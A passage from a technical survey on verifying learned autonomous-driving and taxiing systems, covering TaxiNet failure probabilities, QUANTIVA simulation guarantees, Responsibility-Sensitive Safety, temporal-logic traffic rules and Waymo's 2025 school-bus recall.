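Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the same idea to TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiway network, whose estimates a controller uses to keep the aircraft on the centre line. They divided the aircraft's sideways position into five bands and its heading into three, and counted the network's errors on 11,108 images from Boeing. It chose the right position band in 62.4% of images and the right heading band in 70.0%. Simple models of the controller and of the aircraft's motion completed the chain. The system fails if the aircraft is more than 8 m from the centre line or points more than 35° away from it. In PRISM the question about heading reads

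P=? [F he = −1]

which asks for the probability that the heading eventually ("F") reaches the error state, coded as −1.

The network also has a runtime guard that runs on every image before the controller uses the output. It checks for patterns in the activity of the network's last layers that tend to accompany errors of more than 1 m or 5°. If it finds one, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a fixed number of failed checks in a row. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 (82.1%) passed. Among these, accuracy rose to 65.8% for position and 76% for heading.

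Păsăreanu and colleagues show the resulting failure probabilities only as curves, which are lower with the guard, but their published rates are enough to work out the first two steps by hand. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and points straight ahead gets a wrong command to turn right with probability 0.266, mainly because the network often classifies a straight aircraft as pointing left. The aircraft is then to the right of the line and pointing right, and the probability of another right turn, which takes the heading beyond 35°, is 0.037. The probability of failing this way is the product, 0.98%, and failures to the left add almost nothing. With the guard's rates, the two probabilities are 0.237 and 0.018, and the product is 0.43%, so the guard more than halves the risk, provided that the system gets a usable picture in time.

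According to the study, the system very rarely aborts. This finding again depends on treating failures as independent, because the model uses the same 82.1% chance of passing for every new picture. The probability of three failures in a row is then about 0.6%. But in fog, the next picture may fail for the same reason as the last.

The rates are estimates. The network recognised a straight heading in 4,748 of 7,035 images, or 67.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 68.6% by the usual formula. It put 35.6% of the images from the far right of the taxiway in the correct band, but there were only 629 of these, and the interval is about 32% to 39%. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to account for this uncertainty in the chain. FACT replaces every rate with a parameter and uses the counts to calculate an interval for the probability of failure, at confidence levels from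 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard, and more images would narrow them further.

This calculation takes much longer than the one for a single number. PRISM needed less than 0.1 seconds for a horizon of N = 30, but FACT did not get beyond N = 4 within two hours. FACT's intervals also leave out every error that did not occur in the test. For example, the detector did not report "right" for any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so this error has probability zero in the model. By the rule for zero observed errors, its true rate could be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence.

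### Light that lasts for many frames

Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images in operation come from one fixed distribution, and that the test images are independent samples from it. A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between the test images and those encountered on the taxiway. If the proportion of night images in the test set is too low, a larger set with the same proportion gives a narrower interval around the wrong value.

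Watson and colleagues show how large this error can be. They analysed bright and dark images separately. TaxiNet's heading accuracy is 91% on the bright images and 54% on the dark ones. The overall figure of 70.0% is not close to either, and implies that about 43% of the images were bright. On an airfield where 90% of movements are in bright light, overall accuracy would be 87.5%.

They made a separate chain for each kind of light and defined a scenario as 20 time steps in one of them. Each scenario has a summary with two parts. The matrix A contains the probability of getting from each starting state to each end state without an error, and the vector b contains the probability of an error from each starting state. For two scenarios in a row, the summary is

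A = A₁A₂ and b = b₁ + A₁b₂

The second equation adds the errors in the first scenario to those that happen in the second after the aircraft has survived the first. Watson and colleagues needed about 80 seconds to compute the TaxiNet summaries, which they can then combine into long sequences with little further computation. PRISM took 482 seconds to analyse one sequence of 64 bright scenarios directly.

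The table gives the highest possible probability of failure for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The calculation assumes the worst starting position for the remaining probability, which is at most 10%.

| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| bright, bright | 0.030 |
| bright, dark | 0.323 |
| dark, bright | 0.368 |
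| dark, dark | 0.551 |
| one pooled matrix for all images | 0.307 |

The pooled matrix treats the lighting as if it were drawn at random at every step. Its result is ten times too high for an aircraft that always taxis in bright light, and little more than half the true value for one that always taxis in the dark. Separate matrices solve this only for conditions that someone has identified and labelled. Within each condition, the model still assumes that errors are independent from step to step, so a stretch of glare or a dirty lens would make its result wrong in the same way.

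When nobody knows the order of the scenarios in advance, Watson and colleagues use a bound. They look for a set of starting conditions from which every scenario fails with a probability of at most ε, and to which the aircraft returns after every scenario it survives. After k scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The proof for bright scenarios alone uses ε = 0.01, which gives an upper bound of 4.9% after five scenarios. The proof for any mixture of bright and dark scenarios uses ε = 0.306, which raises the bound to 84%. That bound is valid but of little use to an operator.

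Watson and colleagues also analysed a simulated model racing car that estimates its position from 21 lidar distances. The scenarios are track segments instead of lighting conditions, and the controller always knows which kind of segment it is on. From a good starting position, the highest probability of failure was 0.338 for four left turns, 0.069 for four right turns, and zero to two decimal places for four straights. A designer could conclude that the car is better suited to a clockwise track. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the absolute numbers too literally, because both case studies use coarse vehicle models.

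### QUANTIVA: simulating whole runs

One way to avoid the independence assumption is to run the complete driving system in a simulator and measure only how the run ends. If the detector misses the same pedestrian in 20 successive frames, those misses affect the result without anyone having to model them. *QUANTIVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) did this with Interfuser, a learned driving system, in the simulator CARLA, without a confusion matrix or access to the system's inner workings.

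Each traffic scenario has up to 12 adjustable settings, including speeds, distances and eight for weather and light. For a combination of settings θ, the function ρ(θ) is the smallest distance to another road user during the run. The specification is ρ(θ) ≥ 0.2 m. Because one simulation takes about two minutes, Li and colleagues train a small network f with two hidden layers of 50 units to predict ρ from the settings. They then run the simulator on fresh random settings and record the largest prediction error, λ. The number of runs K has to satisfy

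K ≥ (2/ε) · (ln(1/η) + 1)

The chosen values, ε = 0.01 and η = 0.001, require 1,582 runs. With 99.9% confidence, the prediction is off by more than λ for at most 1% of settings. The small network has only a few inputs with a physical meaning, like those of ACAS Xu, so verification tools can handle it. If these tools prove that f(θ) − λ is at least 0.2 m for all settings, the driving system itself keeps at least that distance in at least 99% of them, with the same confidence.

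If the proof fails but no simulated run violates the rule, the 99% guarantee still holds, though it then rests only on the sampled runs, which are a weaker basis. Li and colleagues also split the range of the most influential setting in half and repeat the procedure on each half.

Li and colleagues tested Interfuser in five traffic scenarios, four of them at two locations, for nine cases in total. Interfuser passed in five cases: emergency braking and following a pedestrian at both locations, and one of the two pedestrian crossings. In two of these five, the proof covered all settings. At the other crossing, they divided the settings in half and found 591 violations among 2,933 samples in one half and 144 among 2,933 in the other. Interfuser also failed when another car cut in or ran a red light.

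A 99% guarantee still allows failures. Li and colleagues searched for them in four of the cases that had passed, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies the most dangerous settings found so far. They spent up to 14 days on each case. In one case of following a pedestrian, 6 of 3,150 runs broke the rule, and the smallest distance was 1.9 cm. All six runs used settings for which the proof had not succeeded.

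Large values of λ also exposed faults that the distance rule does not cover. In one emergency-braking case, λ was 8.21 m for all settings and 1.32 m after a split by the height of the sun. In such cases, Li and colleagues found that Interfuser stopped in the middle of the road for distant red lights, and sometimes for red lights that did not exist. A stationary car easily keeps its distance, so a test of this rule alone would have passed these runs.

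The simulations took an average of 390 hours per case. If developers change the network, they have to repeat the simulations, whereas with a Markov model they need only new error rates. The result also applies only to the tested range. In the emergency-braking cases the car ahead drove at no more than 9 km/h, so the guarantee does not cover braking at normal town speeds.

The 99% is also a share of settings drawn evenly from their ranges, not of journeys on real roads, so dense fog counts as much as a clear sky even if fog is rare where the car will drive. Li and colleagues say their method does not yet apply directly to real roads, because nobody can sample traffic and weather uniformly there or describe them completely with a few parameters.

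## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: exact rules for the planner around learned parts

A planner is easier to specify than a detector because it works with positions and speeds instead of pixels. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) use these quantities to define Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of exact rules for how a car may move. They developed it at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS doesn't restrict how the planner computes its commands, so the planner can be a neural network that developers retrain as often as they like. A short program can check each command against the rules.

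The rules are an interpretation of the duty of care, the legal requirement to take reasonable care not to harm others. They express five common-sense principles mathematically: don't run into the car ahead, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash whenever you can without causing another.

### The safe following distance

Suppose the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind is accelerating at that moment, needs some time to react and then brakes less hard than the car in front. The distance between them is safe if they still don't touch. The minimum is

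d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)}

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during that time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car achieves at the least.
- b_max is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term subtracts the front car's braking distance. For two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the result is 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m. The common two-second rule gives 40 m at this speed.

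The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| none | 43 m |
| response time of 0.8 s | 55 m |
| own braking of at least 6 m/s² | 24 m |
| front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| front car can stop instantly | 68 m |

### The proper response and the proof

If the distance falls below the minimum, the situation is dangerous and the rear car owes what RSS calls a proper response. For the time ρ it may do anything except accelerate by more than a. After that it must brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not drive off while the distance is still too short. The front car must not brake harder than b_max. The main duty of the rear car is a functional property of the planner:

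the distance has been unsafe for at least ρ ⇒ acceleration ≤ −b_min

The precondition refers to positions, speeds and a timer, and the postcondition to the planner's command. Neither refers to an image.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that, on a single lane, a car that always responds properly never hits the car ahead. The proof starts at a moment when the distance is safe. If it stays safe, the cars cannot collide, because they would have to get too close first. If it becomes unsafe, the gap at that instant is still just large enough for the worst case, because d_min is calculated for that case. The rear car therefore either restores a safe distance or stops in time. It may drive off again only when the distance is safe, and the same argument then applies. The proof covers a drive of any length, provided that the front car never brakes harder than b_max and never reverses.

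On a road with several lanes, each car also has a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only if both distances are unsafe. The distance that became unsafe last determines the response. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthwise, so if they drift too close sideways, they must stop moving towards each other. If one car follows another in the same lane, the rear car must brake when the gap becomes unsafe. A car computes its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. This works because the rules never force a car to speed up. A rule requiring a car to accelerate when someone approached fast from behind could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

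Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use these definitions to prove that no collisions occur if all road users comply. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for the lengthwise rules in KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems with continuous motion and discrete decisions. The paper also derives Python code from the verified model in steps that preserve the proof.

Under the same definitions, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to respond properly. A driver who cuts in too closely is responsible even if the other car hits theirs from behind. A driver with a green light is still responsible for hitting a car stuck in the junction if there was enough distance to brake.

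### A checker around the learned planner

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an RSS rule as a pair of a condition P and a response α, with a proof that carrying out α from any state in which P holds causes no collision. This has the same form as the specification of the sorting routine. The pair fits the simplex architecture, in which any kind of planner drives the car while P holds. If P fails, a switch transfers control to a simple controller that carries out α. The switch returns control to the planner once P holds with some margin. Engineers then only have to prove properties of the switch and the simple controller, and retraining the planner doesn't affect these proofs.

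A planner can also obey the rule from the start. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, point out that a rule written as an inequality, such as a minimum distance, can directly constrain the calculation of a trajectory. In Mobileye's 2017 design, the planner chooses every tenth of a second from about 10,000 manoeuvres, such as following a certain car two seconds behind, and machine learning helps to rate them. If the ratings are inaccurate, the ride is uncomfortable or slow, but RSS still limits the commands. Like the minimum-distance rule, RSS does not prevent needless braking.

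The checker needs the positions and speeds of other cars. In most autonomous vehicles, this information comes from the same learned perception that the planner uses. *Certified Control* argues that the classic runtime monitor, a simple safety controller that watches over a complex one, is insufficient for autonomous vehicles and proposes a different architecture.

### What the sensors have to deliver

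The proofs assume that the car perceives the situation correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception errors separately, using probabilities. They distinguish a safety-critical miss, where the sensors make a dangerous situation look safe, from a safety-critical ghost, where a safe situation looks dangerous. A ghost can cause a crash if the car brakes hard at high speed with another car behind it.

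This gives the perception system a requirement that can be stated without referring to pixels. Except with a small probability, it must classify a situation as "dangerous" or "safe" just as a calculation from the true positions and speeds would. Missing a parked car that is far enough away doesn't count as an error. RSS provides a formula for separating harmless misses from dangerous ones, which required a simulation in the emergency-braking experiments. Developers still need recordings with the true positions.

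Errors that only affect comfort have a looser limit. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the manoeuvre chosen from the sensor data must be at most ε worse than the one the planner would choose with perfect information. A limit on errors in metres can't replace this requirement. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle 150 m away. A position error of 5 m is about 3% of the distance, but it can make a vehicle on the roadside appear to be in the car's lane, where the car would have to brake at 3 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways positions relative to the lane.

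For safety-critical errors, their target is 10⁻⁹ per hour, which would take more than a billion hours of driving to demonstrate directly. They propose three separate sensing systems that vote on whether the situation is safe. If each has a probability of at most p for a miss and at most p for a ghost, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

6·c·p²

The factor 6 comes from three pairs of systems and two kinds of error. The factor c is how many times more often two systems fail together than they would if their errors were independent. With c = 1, each system may make each kind of error about once in 77,000 hours. By the usual rule for error-free tests, about 230,000 hours are enough to show this with 95% confidence, so the task is thousands of times smaller.

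The saving depends on c. If 1% of each system's errors coincide with an error of the same kind in each of the others, c is about 775 and the bound is 775 times the target. Testing the systems one at a time, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest, gives no information about c. At c = 1, a given pair of systems would miss the same danger about once in six billion hours, so measuring c directly would take more driving than the test they wanted to avoid.

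They argue that c is small because the sensors have different weaknesses. Metal objects can confuse radar but not cameras, and bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. The car would also drive slowly in fog, which makes sudden braking less dangerous. This argument is plausible for weather, but less convincing for an overturned lorry or a person in an unusual costume if the networks behind all the sensors learned from similar examples. Having several sensors did not prevent the Uber accident in Tempe. In Mobileye's *When It Comes to AV Safety, Experience Counts*, written the week after the accident, Shashua himself called detecting and classifying objects a challenging task.

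### Choosing the parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the parameters trade safety against usefulness. If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. If b_max is unlimited, every car ahead counts as a stationary obstacle and normal traffic is impossible. They want regulators to set reasonable values, possibly with different ones for people and machines, or for dry and icy roads.

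Other researchers have based the values on recorded traffic. *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), which presents a planner based on an extended RSS, cites studies of German motorways and of ordinary drivers in everyday traffic. *SafeCast* (2025) builds RSS into a network that predicts how other road users will move. It uses a response time of 0.8 s on motorways, which adds 12 m to the safe distance in the example above. It estimates acceleration and braking limits from data because they vary with weather, vehicle and driving style. Fitted values suit a predictor, which should match what drivers usually do. But for the proof, b_max has to cover the hardest braking that ever occurs, which is so rare that recordings may not include it.

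Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, calculated how much the safe distance depends on the braking values. Intel, which was running RSS in a test fleet with Mobileye, funded the work. The table gives some of their safe distances in metres for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h). Braking is in g, where 1 g is 9.8 m/s².

| Hardest braking of the front car | Own braking 0.05–0.1 g | 0.1–0.3 g | 0.4–0.5 g | 0.6–1.0 g |
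|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.3 g | 621.0 | 263.8 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 | 338.2 | 70.3 | 40.5 |
| over 1 g | 727.2 | 370.0 | 102.2 | 72.4 |

Each figure assumes the worst case within its range. A car that always had to allow for ice would stay about 700 m behind the car ahead, even on a dry summer road. A car that keeps 40.5 m because it expects good grip needs hundreds of metres if it is on ice and the car ahead is not. Slopes, bends, worn tyres and overheated brakes also change the values, and the car cannot measure the brakes of the vehicle in front.

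Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small parts, called micro-ODDs, such as "flat and dry" or "steep with possible ice". Engineers prove safety for the worst case in each part, and the car switches between parts according to what it knows, for example when it approaches a bridge in near-freezing weather. The proof holds if the car has chosen the right part. This limits the uncertainty to whether the current conditions lie within the stated bounds, and the car can be cautious when it doesn't know. Koopman and colleagues concede that this might look like merely moving the uncertainty elsewhere. Judging the conditions again depends on perception, and they leave the mathematics of switching to later work.

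They also found crashes that the formula does not prevent. It compares only where the cars come to rest, which is enough only if the front car brakes at least as hard as the rear one, as the original proof assumes. If the braking values in the first example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at no more than 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's final position. But the rear car gains on the front car during the response time and would hit it before the rear car's better brakes took effect. The corrected formula by Koopman and colleagues gives 2.4 m.

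### Blameless crashes and hidden road users

A car can comply with RSS and still kill someone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian who waits at a red light while a car approaches on green. Under RSS, the car may assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it need not slow down. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible. RSS does require the car to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash, but only once the situation is dangerous. Many human drivers would slow down earlier if they saw a child at the kerb.

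When Mobileye promoted RSS as an industry standard, some people saw an attempt to avoid liability, according to Xconomy's *Mobileye Sets Safety-Based Rules of the Road for Self-Driving Tech* (2018). Shashua replied that the model was meant to answer basic questions such as what safety means. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) requires that failures be at least as rare as for human drivers and that the system avoid unreasonable risk, with the company stating openly where it draws the line. The first requirement limits harm statistically, which following the RSS rules alone does not do.

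Hidden road users require similar compromises. At 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop. It would have to keep at least that distance to be safe from a stationary car hidden behind the one in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that motorway drivers often follow much more closely, so RSS lets a car assume that the driver ahead has kept a safe distance from whatever is in front of them. If that driver hasn't, and swerves at the last moment, the following car may hit the stationary one. Neither car in the crash has broken a rule, but the driver who swerved has, so the result for full compliance still holds.

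A car may also assume that nobody will run out from behind a parked vehicle. Koopman and colleagues agree that traffic would come to a standstill if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out. They would let the assumption depend on the situation, so that the car slows to a crawl when a ball rolls into the street.

### IEEE 2846 and work since 2025

In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published a standard on assumptions of this kind, IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model must consider. The standard does not require RSS, but the two are closely connected. Jack Weast, who helped write up a later revision of the RSS paper, chaired the standard's working group until 2022, when Francesca Favaro of Waymo became acting chair (IEEE,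 *June 2022 Status Report*, 2022).

IEEE's working group says that the standard doesn't cover errors in perception and prediction, and that compliance doesn't guarantee that the whole system is safe. In April 2025, IEEE (2025) published a companion, IEEE 3321, on deciding which assumptions apply in a given situation and finding values or ranges for them. An amendment, 2846a-2025, extends the main standard to more scenarios and types of road user.

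Mobileye still bases its cars' driving policy on RSS, according to its *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to cars that run some of their computing on remote machines. Any delay in the connection adds to the response time, and in the first example each extra tenth of a second adds almost 4 m to the safe distance.

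Testers also use RSS to judge crashes in simulation. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates dangerous manoeuvres by another vehicle, then replaces the threatened car's response with a reference driver's to check whether the result depends on how that car reacted. The main reference is a model linked to UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, and RSS is an additional check. One reason for this choice is that the UN-linked model adjusts its braking gradually, as people do, whereas a rule that only separates safe from unsafe switches abruptly.

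*Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) replaces the fixed division of duties with a model trained on recordings of people. The model learns how much each road user tends to deviate from their preferred path to keep an encounter safe, and it outputs a range of possible divisions for each scene. These divisions describe how people share the effort of avoiding each other, which may differ from how a court would assign blame after a crash.

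## Stopping for school buses: a traffic rule in logic and a fleet that broke it

A car can keep every distance that RSS requires and still break the law, for example by driving slowly past a stopped school bus while children get off. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff note in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022) that RSS has no basis in national traffic law. Their group at the Technical University of Munich translates traffic law into temporal logic so that a program can check whether a car has obeyed it.

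### From legal text to formula

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues argue that traffic rules are usually vague because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence, but that engineers can check an autonomous car against exact conditions because it records its surroundings. In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), they translate German motorway rules in four steps. They first collect relevant material from the German traffic code, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Next, they write each rule as an exact sentence in ordinary language, including the situations in which it applies. They then define the predicates the sentence needs and finally join them into a formula.

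Lawyers can check the ordinary-language version without reading logic. This is useful because user studies have cast doubt on how well people understand STL formulas, as Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) mention in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*.

The predicates are small, so engineers can reuse them in other rules. For example, "in the same lane" is true if two cars share at least one lane, and "in front of" is true if the other car's rear bumper is further along the road than this car's front bumper. The formulas use metric temporal logic, which has time windows like STL but treats every predicate as either true or false. It also has operators for the past, such as "once, in the last 3 s".

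Many legal terms need a number before a program can evaluate them. The two Munich studies chose these, among others:

| Term | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane are driving at 10 km/h or less |
| only slightly faster | less than 20 km/h faster |
| braking abruptly on an empty road | braking harder than 2 m/s² |
| stopping at a stop sign | at most 0.1 m/s for 3 s, with the stop line less than 1 m ahead |
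| endangering another vehicle at a junction | making it brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 m, or leaving less than 1 s before it arrives or 0.5 s after it has left |

Maierhofer and colleagues list these numbers as user-defined parameters. The German rule for a stop sign requires drivers to stop and give way, and the researchers chose the three seconds, so a driver who violates the formula by stopping for only two may still comply with the law.

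Exceptions can go into the condition that triggers a rule. If another car cuts in, the distance to it is suddenly too short through no fault of the driver behind, who then gets three seconds to restore it:

always (the other car is in the same lane ∧ it is in front ∧ it did not start to cut in during the last 3 s ⇒ the distance to it is safe)

"Starts to cut in" means that the other car is cutting in now and was not a moment earlier. Exceptions can also go after the arrow. German drivers may not drive faster than a vehicle in a lane to their left, so the formula for this rule requires that one of three exceptions applies whenever a car does so. One exception covers a car that is only slightly faster than congested traffic on its left.

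This works only for exceptions that someone has thought of. Halder and colleagues think that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often intractable, so they rank the rules by priority instead, as rulebooks also do.

### How well people comply

Maierhofer and colleagues checked the motorway formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

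| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| keep to the speed limits | 77.92% |
| do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.93% |
| do not drive faster than traffic on the left | 99.17% |
| do not impede the traffic flow | 99.79% |
| all rules together | 36.56% |

Three further rules govern stopping, turning and reversing, and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. All three scored 100%, but the recordings contain no situations where they apply.

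The safe-distance formula is lenient, so it does not explain the low figure for that rule. It assumes a reaction time of 0.3 s and nearly equal braking, so it requires a gap of only about 11 m between two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h). A two-second gap would be 60 m. The speed rule is stricter because it has no tolerance, so a lorry at 81 km/h breaks its limit of 80 km/h.

At most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, since the shares that broke each rule add up to 65.3% and 63.4% broke at least one. Each recording lasts only several seconds. An "always" formula gets harder to satisfy as the recording gets longer, so even fewer vehicles would comply over a whole journey.

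At two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign formula. But fewer than half can have passed a stop sign, and the rest satisfied the formula automatically, so at least about a fifth of those that passed one must have broken the rule. Maierhofer and colleagues found that drivers rolled slowly over the line without stopping, or stopped on it or just beyond it.

### The school-bus rule in two versions

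American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus while children get on or off. In Texas, drivers approaching a stopped bus displaying these signals must stop and stay stopped, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, notes in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

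The Munich junction rules leave out buses, but the same method works for them. Three predicates are enough for a simple version:

- start: a stopped school bus with active signals is less than 50 m ahead, and a moment earlier this was not the case.
- halted: the car's speed is at most 0.1 m/s, and the bus is still ahead of it.
- over: the red lights are off and the stop arm is folded in.

In STL, the rule "the car stops" is then

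always (start ⇒ eventually, from 0 to 8 s, halted)

and the rule "the car stops and stays stopped until the signals end" is

always (start ⇒ eventually, from 0 to 8 s, [halted ∧ (halted until over)])

The stopping rule has the same structure as the stop-sign formula. That structure is adequate at a stop sign because the driver may continue after stopping and giving way. At a school bus, it omits most of the driver's duty, which is to keep waiting after stopping. The following invented trace satisfies the stopping rule but violates the waiting rule.

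| Time | Speed | Distance to the bus | Signals | Halted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 40 m | on | no |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 15 m | on | yes |
| 9 s | 0 m/s | 15 m | on | yes |
| 11 s | 3 m/s | 12 m | on | no |
| 15 s | 9 m/s | 12 m past it | on | no |
| 20 s | 10 m/s | 62 m past it | off | no |

The car stops after 5 s, within the 8 s allowed, so it satisfies the stopping rule. The waiting rule requires it to stay stopped until 20 s, but it drives off after 9 s.

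The satisfaction margin is not very useful here. For the stopping rule it cannot exceed 0.1, because a car's speed cannot fall below zero. For the waiting rule it is about −62, because the car was 62 m past the bus when the signals ended. This value depends mainly on how long the signals stayed on after the car had passed, not on how close the car came to a child.

Both formulas still need exceptions. A car travelling at full speed cannot stop in time if the signals come on when it is 10 m away. The Munich rule for yellow traffic lights deals with a similar case by requiring a car to stop only if it can do so without braking harder than 4 m/s². Both formulas also require a car to stop even if the signals end while it is slowing down.

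Manas and colleagues describe an experimental system that retrieves the relevant law when the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights. A language model then advises the planner to stop. That advice covers only the stopping rule, so the system would have to keep checking until the signals end.

### Atlanta, Austin and the 2025 recall

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed one of its cars driving around a school bus. On 17 October the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), on 22 September the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and at first stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and along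 its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off nearby. NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Atlanta's public schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The Austin school district counted 19 from the start of the school year. In one of these, the car passed the bus just after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road, as NPR reported in *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). No one was injured.

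Waymo updated its whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and announced a recall on 5 December. The recall required no workshop visits because the cars already had the new software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. In it, Waymo reports that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could drive on before the signals ended. The trace above breaks the waiting rule in the same way.

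According to Waymo, the fault came from a second requirement, that a car keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. In a release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, Waymo changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and made the car drive on. The corrective update gives waiting for the bus precedence over keeping out of its way.

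This explanation does not cover all the reports. Atlanta's count goes back to May, three months before the release. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the fault, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The two school districts had reported 25 cases by 14 November or soon after, though some may not have led to citations. The earliest event that Waymo attributes to the fault also differs from the trace above. The car only slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) before driving on, which would violate even the stopping rule.

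Nobody involved disputed what the car should have done, and Waymo itself describes driving on as inappropriate. Its filing does not show whether it had written the rule as a formula or tested the August release against it, so the case is not evidence for or against formal specifications.

### After the update

Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that the updates had raised performance "to a level better than human drivers" (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year in Austin, and the school district decided to publish videos of the violations (*Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses*, Las Vegas Review-Journal, 2025). The district counted at least five violations after an update that Waymo had presented as the fix (*Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its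 Self-Driving Cars*, BGR). Some of these may have happened before 17 November, while Waymo was still installing the update.

The NTSB's preliminary account of an incident on 12 January 2026 describes a different kind of failure from the one in the recall. An empty Waymo car approaching a school bus from the opposite direction in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

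A monitor with a perfect version of the waiting rule could have missed this violation. If the car's software accepted the assistant's answer as the value of "the signals are active", the predicate became false and the rule no longer required the car to wait. In the fault Waymo described in December, the software had responded to the bus, but another requirement overrode the wait. Changing the order of those two requirements would not correct a wrong answer about the signals. The NTSB is still investigating the January case and others in Austin, and has not determined a probable cause.

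On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem, covering 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the update (quoted in Engadget, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026" (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). In early December, the Albanian news site Albeu reported that NHTSA was still assessing whether the update had worked (*SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*, 2026).

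### Violations without a count of buses

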